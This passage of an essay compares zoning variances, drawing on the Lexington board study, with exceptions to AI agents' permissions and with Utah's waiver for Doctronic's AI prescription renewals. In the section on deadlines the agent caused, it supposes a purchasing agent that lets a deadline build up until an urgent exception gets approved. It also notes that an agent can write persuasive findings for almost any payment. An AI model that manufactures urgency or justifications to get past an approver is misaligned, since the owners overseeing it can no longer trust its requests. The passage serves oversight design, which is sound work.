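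Even if all of that was true, it did not justify the variance, because the report hardly compared the site with its neighbours. The county's plan described the entire canyon as mountainous. If houses next door would be just as expensive to build, the owner had no special hardship, and the remedy was to change the zoning or challenge it directly. The court also doubted that a site as large as 28 acres could differ so much from the rest of its zone. A few variances of that size would remake the zone without a vote by the legislature.

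The court held that a board must make findings that "bridge the analytic gap" between the evidence and the decision. A reviewing court then checks both halves of the bridge: whether substantial evidence supports the findings, and whether the findings support the decision. For the room beside the rock, it would look like this:

- **Evidence:** a survey of the plot and of the other plots on the street.
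- **Finding:** this is the only plot on the street where rock blocks building everywhere except beside the boundary.
- **Decision:** the owner may build three feet closer to the boundary than the rule allows.

A board that wrote only "special circumstances exist" would be stating a conclusion without the facts behind it. Tobriner disapproved of findings that merely repeat the wording of the law. The requirement to state facts is fairly modest, since courts must resolve reasonable doubts in the board's favour. But the board must show its reasoning, which makes it harder to grant a variance merely because the applicant's story is sympathetic. The losing side can also see whether it has grounds to sue.

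The opinion compares zoning to a contract in which owners accept limits on their own land because their neighbours accept the same limits. An unjustified variance lets one owner avoid those limits while still benefiting from the neighbours' compliance.

A variance normally "runs with the land", as the law firm McBrayer puts it, so later owners get the benefit without asking again. This is because the hardship that justifies a variance comes from the land and remains after a sale. In a Kentucky case McBrayer mentions, an appeal court approved a variance for a house closer to the street than the rules allowed, because a sinkhole in the back yard left no room farther back.

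### What Lexington's board did

Dukeminier and Stapleton (1962), in *The Zoning Board of Adjustment*, examined all 167 cases that came before the board in Lexington, Kentucky, over 17 months in 1960 and 1961. The local law required an owner to meet five conditions, close to New York's present test for a use variance, even for a change in dimensions. The board's decisions on variances were as follows, leaving out two unusual use cases:

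| Type of request | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | 3 | 7 |
| Dimensions, other than signs | 44 | 7 |
| Signs, before September 1960 | 3 | 11 |
| Signs, from September 1960 | 26 | 2 |

Judging by the petitions and minutes, at most 20 of the 51 requests about dimensions met the legal test. No more than a dozen of the owners even tried to show that their plot was unusual. The files on the three use variances contained nothing close to the required proof. One of the three allowed a petrol station in a residential district, although the planning commission had already refused to rezone the land and 13 neighbours objected.

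The city's planning staff inspected each site and advised the board. The board followed their advice when they favoured a variance, but it also granted about two-thirds of the 75 requests they recommended refusing. The sudden change on signs came when one board member was replaced, though the study can't prove that the new member caused it.

The board also seldom gave reasons. Its minutes were usually a brief paragraph written by a secretary. In April 1960 it let one owner keep a carport that stood too close to the boundary, and in May it ordered an owner two doors away to tear one down. Dukeminier and Stapleton found nothing in the files that explained the difference.

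Appeals did little to correct this. An owner or neighbour who wanted a proper record for a court had to hire a stenographer for the hearing. Few did, and only two of the 167 cases went to court.

The thin minutes also limit the study, because an owner may have given evidence aloud that nobody wrote down. Dukeminier and Stapleton doubted that this happened often, since they and their students had watched the board's hearings for years. Lexington was also just one city, more than sixty years ago, but the pattern appeared elsewhere. They cite figures for Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the board granted 48 of 57 use variances and 51 of 59 variances for dimensions in 1952, without giving a reason in any decision. Kentucky later tightened its law. The statute in Justia's *Findings necessary for granting variances* requires a board to find that a variance won't harm the public or allow an unreasonable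 circumvention of the zoning rules before granting it.

### Who came to object

Lexington's board granted 63% of petitions when someone came to object and 85% when nobody did. It granted 91% when neighbours supported the petition or accepted it on conditions. The number of objectors ranged from one to 120 but made no clear difference. Objections seemed to matter far more in Philadelphia, where over nine weeks in 1954 the board granted 24% of variance requests that drew objectors and 79% of those that didn't.

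These gaps don't show how much objectors influenced the decisions, because worse projects presumably attract more objectors. Twenty-five people opposed a Lexington man's request to keep goats in a residential district, complaining that the animals ate their hedges, but the board might well have refused the request even if nobody had objected.

Dukeminier and Stapleton argue that a board should give little weight to opposition as such. Neighbours can supply facts about a project's effects, but their dislike of it is not evidence of whether the owner suffers a hardship. An empty hearing room is not evidence of this either, because neighbours may stay away if they are busy or hope to ask for a variance themselves one day.

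### What a high grant rate can mean

Lexington's board granted 76 of about 100 variance requests, although the researchers read the petitions and found that most were weak. That finding matters because, as with English councils and permission prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers were careless, since owners with weak cases may never apply.

The rules themselves may also have been at fault, and Dukeminier and Stapleton came to think this was the deeper problem. In 1956 an undertaker wanted to reopen a funeral home in a Black neighbourhood of Lexington. The neighbours were happy to have it but opposed rezoning the plot for business, because a later owner could then have opened almost any kind of shop there. The undertaker admitted there was no legal hardship, and the planning staff advised the board that it had no power to help. The board granted a variance anyway.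 No public body had the legal power to approve one harmless use on one plot, so the board took that power for itself.

Frequent exceptions are therefore some evidence against a rule, but less than their number suggests, because one exception can lead to others. Lexington required petrol stations to keep their signs 12 feet from the edge of the plot. In 1954 the board let Standard Oil put a sign 2 feet from the edge. It had a good reason, since only half of the new road had been built and the sign would still stand 42 feet from the traffic. The planning director advised the board to enforce the full distance once the road was finished, but the board didn't. Over roughly the next five years it granted all 21 similar requests, though only two involved the same special circumstances.

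The later applicants had a real complaint, since a sign that obeys the rule is harder to notice behind a row of signs that don't. But the board had created that disadvantage by granting the earlier exceptions. Most of the twenty-two exceptions show only that the board had stopped enforcing the 12-foot requirement, not that the requirement was too strict. To judge whether a rule is bad, it makes more sense to count the exceptions that would have been justified if nobody had received one before.

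Lexington's ordinance already contained a remedy. The board could grant a variance only after finding that the problem was not so "typical or recurrent" that a general rule could deal with it. In practice the board skipped this step. If it had followed the requirement, it would have sent the petrol stations to the planning commission after the first few cases.

### A variance for the $3,200 deposit

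None of these sources discusses AI agents, so what follows is inference. Suppose the small firm still has its first payment rule, and the purchasing agent asks to pay the $3,200 deposit to a new supplier of boxes. A record of the exception could fit on one page:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may pay listed suppliers up to $500 per payment. |
| Special circumstance | A flood closed our usual box factory on March 2. A customer may cancel a $20,000 order if we ship after March 20. |
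| Evidence | The factory's notice, the customer's contract, and written quotes from our two other listed suppliers (delivery March 27 and April 3) and from the new one (March 16). |
| Other ways tried | The new supplier refused a smaller deposit and refused payment on delivery. Both emails are attached. |
| Finding | No listed supplier can deliver in time. Keeping to the rule would put a $20,000 order at risk to protect $3,200. |
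| Least departure | One payment of $3,200 to this supplier. The supplier doesn't join the list, and the $500 limit stays. |
| Conditions | The owner confirms the bank account by phoning a number from the company register. The supplier promises in writing to refund the deposit if it ships late. |
| Expiry | When the agent makes the payment, or at 5 p.m. on March 6, whichever comes first. |
| Who is told | The bookkeeper, who can stop the payment until noon on March 6, and the packing manager. |
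| Decided by | The owner, March 5. |

The deposit breaks two different kinds of rules. The $500 limit resembles a rule about dimensions. If a listed supplier's bill came to $530, the owner could just weigh the benefit against the risk. The supplier list is more like a rule about use, because paying an unlisted supplier adds the risk that the supplier is a fraud. A stricter test makes sense for that rule, and the record meets it by ruling out each listed supplier in turn.

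It would be easy to write a worse record, such as "The new supplier has good reviews, its price is fair and we need the boxes urgently." Even if all of that were true, the record would have the same gap as the report on Topanga Canyon, because it describes the new supplier without comparing it with the ones the rule already allows.

The size of the exception matters too. "The agent may pay deposits to new suppliers this quarter" would be the firm's equivalent of a 28-acre variance. It would replace the rule for a whole class of payments, so the owner should evaluate it as a rule change.

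### Who should write the finding

Findings are useful partly because they take effort to write. A board member who has to explain why one plot differs from the one next door may realize that the two are alike. A language model can write a fluent finding for almost any payment in seconds, so a well-written finding from the purchasing agent is very weak evidence that the payment is justified. The agent can collect the quotes and fill in most of the record, but the owner should write the finding. One sentence is enough if it explains how the documents support the decision.

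The software should also attach the original documents, so that the owner doesn't rely on the agent's summary of them. The source of a record matters. In Lexington, an architect on the board voted for a variance for a building his firm had designed, and the board's copy of the plans no longer had the firm's name on it.

Writing a full page for every exception would waste more than it saved. If the agent wants to pay a listed supplier's $530 bill, the owner can approve it with a few words, such as "freight went up $30, invoice attached". Dukeminier and Stapleton heard the same objection, that boards lacked time to write opinions, and suggested that members could state their reasons aloud to a stenographer. An owner could likewise dictate the finding into a phone.

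### Deadlines the agent caused

Zoning law is strict about self-created hardship because an owner could otherwise escape a rule by creating the hardship on purpose. Someone who sells half a plot can't then claim hardship because the remaining half is too small to build on. Lexington's board was lenient about this as well. It granted 18 of the 23 requests about dimensions or signs from people who had already built what they were asking for.

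An agent can create hardship by waiting. Suppose there was no flood, and the purchasing agent knew on February 10 that boxes were running low but didn't ask for quotes until March 4, when only the new supplier could deliver in time. The request would fail New York's test for a use variance because the agent created the hardship. But refusing the deposit would punish the firm, which would lose the $20,000 order, rather than the agent.

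New York's approach to area variances seems to fit better here. The owner would count the delay against the request but could still approve it. The record should state who caused the deadline, which the firm can usually check from the agent's logs, since they show when it first read the stock figures. If this happens again, the owner should fix the cause, for instance by having the software request quotes as soon as stock falls below a set level. Otherwise an agent trained to finish tasks could learn that urgent requests get approved more easily, and that waiting makes a request urgent.

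Sometimes the authority shares the blame. The Court of Appeals of Kentucky (2024) considered the case of a Lexington couple whose contractor was building a front wall when a city inspector reportedly said that it appeared to comply. Two days later, when the wall was finished, the city told the contractor that it was too high. The limit had dropped from six feet to four in 2012, and neither the couple nor the contractor knew. They applied for a variance and pointed to the inspector's assurance. Similarly, a bookkeeper might wrongly tell the agent that the box supplier is already on the list, and the agent might then place the order. The owner should record the mistake as the firm's own. The bookkeeper's assurance still doesn't prove that the supplier is safe to pay, so the phone call to confirm the bank account is still necessary.

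### When the exception should end

Permission should last as long as the circumstance that justified it. A variance for a sinkhole can therefore last as long as the sinkhole. The exception for the deposit should end when the payment goes out, because the flood at the box factory is temporary.

The exception should also be tied to the order, not to the agent. If the firm replaces the agent's model on March 5, the new version can still pay the deposit before the deadline, just as a new owner can build beside the sinkhole. After March 6, no agent can use the exception. If the firm recorded the approval as a permission of the agent, it could remain in force long after everyone had forgotten the flood.

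Old exceptions are hard for other people to find, too. Dukeminier and Stapleton point out that nobody recorded Lexington's variances where a house buyer would see them, so a buyer could check the zoning map and still end up next to a prohibited use. A new bookkeeper who reads only the firm's permission rules would likewise miss the exceptions. The firm should keep its exceptions in the same file as its rules and mark which exceptions have expired.

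### When exceptions should change the rule

The small firm could adopt a version of Lexington's forgotten clause. After the third exception for the same reason in three months, the software would stop accepting requests of that kind until the owner either changed the rule or confirmed it. Three is arbitrary, and a busy firm might choose ten. The limit is meant to make the owner look at the exceptions together, because each one may seem reasonable on its own.

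Suppose the owner finds eight exceptions for deposits to new suppliers. For five of them, the record shows that no listed supplier could do the job and that new suppliers in that trade always ask for a deposit. For the other three, it contains little more than "we allowed this last month". Only the first five are evidence that the rule is too strict, because the other three resemble the petrol station signs. The owner should also check how the purchases turned out. If four of the five suppliers delivered on time and the fifth disappeared with the money, the firm needs a better way to check new suppliers before it relaxes the rule on deposits.

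If the purchases went well, the owner could make such deposits a conditional use, as in the firm's use table. The agent would no longer need to show a flood or other special circumstance.

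## Utah's waiver for an AI that renews prescriptions

Utah has granted an AI system a real exception, unlike the firm's hypothetical one for a deposit. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's software could renew patients' prescriptions, a decision the law otherwise reserves for licensed people. By late April most members of the state's medical board had called for the programme's suspension.

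### The law behind the exception

When a prescription runs out of refills, the pharmacist normally has to ask a doctor or another licensed prescriber to authorise more. A company whose software authorised refills by itself would break Utah's rules on unlicensed practice.

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to make temporary exceptions, called regulatory mitigation agreements. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the limits of that power. The head of the agency that regulates the activity must also sign each agreement. An agreement changes how a rule applies to one company for a set period, but only the legislature or the agency can change the rule itself. The first period can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions.

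The statute requires each agreement to state the limits on the AI's use, the safeguards, what the company must tell consumers and what it must report. The office has to audit the company while the agreement is in force.

A landowner gets a variance because a rule causes hardship on one plot, whereas Utah's office grants a waiver mainly to gather evidence about the rule. The office argues that most rules are older than the technology and can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent. A supervised trial should show whether the state ought to rewrite the rule for everyone.

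The law also offers a milder tool, the joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how an existing rule applies to an AI system (Utah Legislature, 2024). This resembles a planning official's ruling that an unlisted use is similar to a listed one. An agreement would not have been enough for Doctronic, which needed the state to waive rules.

### What Doctronic may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the signed version, despite its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing rules, also signed it. Its 12-month term began with the last signature, on October 24, 2025, more than ten weeks before the public announcement.

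Under the agreement, the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms, but it doesn't license the AI. The AI also counts as meeting several telehealth rules if it follows the steps in the company's proposal. Doctronic doesn't have to keep the medical records that a telehealth provider must make available to patients.

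The Division also promises not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which describes the named doctor as an accountable practitioner and the licensing standards for such doctors as unchanged. A patient could still sue the doctor, but under the agreement's wording, a doctor named on thousands of renewals who looked at none of them would not risk losing their licence for that alone.

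The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed person wrote the original. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The first list of drugs it could renew had 192, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners.

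A renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the names match.
3. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
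4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, how well the drug works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, and recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor instead of filling it.

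### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the doctors' part in stages:

| Phase | Patients, as first agreed | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The office has since changed phase one so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 successful renewals of blood pressure pills are little evidence of how well the AI handles antidepressants. If the groups are the classes on the drug list, of which there are at least nine, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before all the drugs reach phase two. The small firm could stage its purchasing agent's permissions in the same way, since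 250 sound orders for packaging would be no evidence that the agent can judge a credit agreement.

The change doesn't fix a weakness in the signed agreement, which lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. An official could therefore see almost any result and then decide whether it was good enough. Utah has set specific thresholds for newer pilots in which an AI diagnoses and treats patients. Those pilots must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors, and miss none of the conditions that should stop the AI, before they can apply for lighter review.

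The company may also keep updating the system, including by training it on clinical outcomes. The agreement doesn't require an updated system to go back to phase one, so a new version may work under the lighter review that an earlier version earned.

### Reporting, liability and termination

Every month Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about, along with a random sample of cases with names removed. It must also report any harm it learns of and submit a final report to the office within 30 days of the waiver's end. Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, how the company will use their data, and where they can complain.

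Patients keep every right to sue. If someone sues over Doctronic's work, the company must protect the office and the Division from the cost. The law professor Michelle Mello nevertheless called the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Her concern was reasonable because Doctronic's terms of service, which the state's agreement did not change, said that the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

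Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan isn't adequate. The agreement also ends if a change in the law undermines it and the parties can't agree on new terms. An owner who has built under a variance has much more security but has also put up a building, while Doctronic's service can be switched off overnight. Its patients would then need another way to renew their medicines.

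### The medical board's letter and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office and strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed. Their main objections were these:

- **Renewal is a clinical decision.** Someone has to check whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.
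- **The state left the board out.** Members learned of the agreement only once the system was live.
- **Money may have come before safety.** The board wrote that AI or "other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The directors of the Division and the office refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that many of their suggestions had become safeguards. They also denied any financial interest and invited the board to examine the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

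A footnote added that the board should have decided in a public meeting whether to send such a letter. That may be legally correct, but the state was in a poor position to complain about closed decisions, since it had signed the agreement in October and told the public in January. Neither the agreement nor the reply mentions a public hearing beforehand.

The board gave no evidence for its charge about money, but the state did make favouritism easier to suspect. The agreement says it is not an endorsement, yet the Utah Department of Commerce headed its news release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and quoted the company's two founders on the benefits. A zoning board would look odd issuing a release like that for a developer.

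The state had the better argument on suspension. A doctor who approves each renewal in advance provides much of the protection the board wanted, and stopping phase one would have stopped the collection of evidence about the later phases. But the state's argument doesn't cover phase three, when most renewals would go out without a doctor seeing them. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, acknowledged in its own letter that doctors currently review the renewals, but it opposed letting an AI approve them independently. It pointed out that a refill request may give a doctor a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. That benefit is easy to miss in a trial that counts only whether each renewal was correct.

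The board was also right that it should have heard about the waiver earlier. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised particular drugs on the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The office then removed flecainide. Like neighbours at a variance hearing, the objectors knew something relevant that the state could have learned before launch.

### Should the AI have to see a patient's records?

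Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. It doesn't show that a doctor stopped one of them last week, that the patient's kidneys are failing or that the patient is pregnant. On May 6 the office considered whether to require more, in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It compared three options:

| Option | What happens on the first or second visit |
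|---|---|
| A | Doctronic must obtain the patient's records from another provider, or the patient must have a free video appointment with a Doctronic-affiliated clinician. Otherwise the AI can't renew. |
| B | Doctronic recommends one or the other. A patient who declines gives a reason and can still get the renewal. |
| C | Nothing changes. |

The office chose B. The best argument for this choice is that the AI should be compared with ordinary practice, not with an ideal doctor who reads the whole file. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. A strict rule for Doctronic would hold its AI to a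 standard that people in several settings don't meet.

The office acknowledged the weakness of this comparison, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. It also conceded in the state's memorandum that missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. That concession is probably the strongest argument on the board's side.

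Two of the office's reasons for rejecting option A are less convincing. It argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most, but the memorandum's examples of useful laboratory results include kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins, and both are on the list. The office also worried about access, citing an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Under option A, those people could still have used the free video appointment. Only patients who had no available records and refused the appointment would have lost the service.

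For a few riskier drugs, the office proposed something closer to option A. Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, planned surgery and new painkillers, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. Those patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit around day 90. The office also proposed removing the malpractice waiver from Doctronic's terms and lifting the cap on damages for renewals.

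*Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the medical board, lists better access to records, clearer liability terms and outside checks of the data among the changes to the pilot. So although the board didn't get the suspension it wanted, the pilot that continued differed noticeably from the one it had objected to.

### What the results measure

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where its doctors and the AI disagreed as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as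 service at night and in several languages.

Results from the first five months are more detailed. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report them as percentages. Applied to 1,000 hypothetical requests, they would look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal (72%)** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
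| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted it on the information available | 22 |
| **AI referred the case to a doctor (28%)** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The lower figure is the better guide because the second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. To check for mistaken approvals too, Doctronic would also have needed second opinions on some of the renewals that the first doctor approved. Only the 97% figure would meet the 95% standard that Utah set for its newer pilots.

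A doctor who wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, wasn't necessarily saying that the renewal was wrong. But the agreement rate can hide mistakes. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the AI didn't find out, both the AI and the doctor would probably approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Someone would have to compare a sample of cases with the patients' full records to find such errors.

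The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state has started an independent review.

The absence of serious incidents is encouraging but proves little so far. If none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. Any such result from phase one also reflects the combined work of the AI and a doctor. In phase three, monthly checks of 5–10% of renewals would catch only one or two of the 22 in the table that neither doctor accepted.

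Doctronic's proposal had offered even less direct evidence. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Treating a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

The pilot's benefit to patients is also unproven. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. That 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help. Establishing the benefit requires measuring how many patients would have missed doses without the pilot, and the state has postponed most of those measurements to the later phases.

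The other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests, now that doctors had found many referrals too cautious. The office wrote about making the system less cautious, saying "we aren't rushing to see that happen". That seems wise, because a wrong renewal could put a patient in hospital, while an unnecessary referral takes a doctor only a few minutes.

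### The end of the first term

Utah can waive only its own rules, so the agreement leaves federal law in force, including the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical software. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This isn't an approval, and the agency could still decide to intervene even if nothing changes in Utah.

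The pilot was still in phase one in August, about two months before its first term ended, partly because the 12-month term began at signing rather than at launch. So the state spent nearly the whole term learning how often doctors agree with the AI, and had little chance to learn what happens when doctors don't check its decisions first.

To continue, Doctronic had to request an extension by late September, and the office had to decide before the term ended in late October. Without the office's approval, the waiver would have expired. Around the end of the term, the office's FAQ still described Doctronic as one of Utah's refill pilots. It stated that the office would decide on any continuation but did not announce a decision.

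Meanwhile, the state granted exceptions for three more health pilots in October (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's acne system has broader permissions than Doctronic's because it is allowed to diagnose mild acne and start a treatment. In return, two independent doctors must approve every prescription in its first stage, and a severe incident automatically brings back full review.

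The dispute evidently changed how Utah handles applicants. A working group from the medical board now gives feedback on clinical proposals before the state approves them, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

### A variance without hardship or a hearing

The comparison with zoning is an inference, but the agreement matches a variance on some points and clearly departs from it on others:

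| | Zoning variance | Doctronic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | One property | One named company |
| Test | Hardship caused by the rule | Eligibility, and a use worth studying |
| Before the decision | Public notice and hearing | Private review by clinicians and regulators |
| Reasons | Written findings, in many states | The company's proposal, but no findings by the office |
| Duration | Usually permanent | 12 months, unless extended |
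| Change of owner | Passes to the next owner | Needs the office's written consent |
| Objections afterwards | Neighbours can go to court | Patients can complain, or sue if harmed |

Granting the waiver without a hardship test is defensible. The licensing rule applies to every software company, so it causes Doctronic no special hardship, and an experiment needs a different justification. The waiver's end date and the power to cancel it also make up for some of what Doctronic didn't have to prove.

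The missing hearing is harder to defend, because this waiver affects anyone in Utah who might use the service, whereas a side boundary affects only a few neighbours. The state did publish the agreement, the board's letter and its own replies, which is more than many zoning boards publish. Its May memorandum is much like a set of findings, with evidence, competing options and reasons for the choice, but it came six months after the state had signed the agreement.

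In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies let applicants show they can achieve a rule's purpose by other means. It advised agencies to publish their standards, treat similar applicants alike, state how long each waiver lasts and explain each decision in writing. It also asked them to consider inviting public comment before approving a waiver. The recommendation is for federal agencies and doesn't bind Utah, but it is a fair standard for judging Utah's waiver.

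By that measure, the Doctronic agreement does well on duration. The company's proposal also tries to show that the AI's questions serve the same purpose as a doctor's check. The agreement does badly on public comment and on explaining the original decision. Equal treatment is harder to judge, because later applicants face stricter conditions than Doctronic did at first. The stricter conditions are reasonable if the state has learned from experience and also applies those lessons to Doctronic.

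The Conference also advised agencies that grant many similar waivers to consider changing the rule. Utah now has agreements with three companies to renew prescriptions and, according to its slides, about 40 new proposals. Meanwhile, the legislature has eased the general problem without AI. Since May 6, 2026, patients have been able to refill prescriptions for non-controlled drugs for up to two years (Sheard and Harvey, 2026, *August 2026 Utah State Newsletter*). That should reduce the number of renewals that doctors or the AI must approve. It also makes the pilot's benefits harder to measure, because the rule changed for everyone halfway through the trial.

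The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create similar waivers from federal rules. AI companies could apply through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for two-year waivers, renewable for up to ten years in total. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Ten years is a long time for an experiment, and Utah's three-year limit would force the state to decide much sooner whether to change the rule or start enforcing it again.
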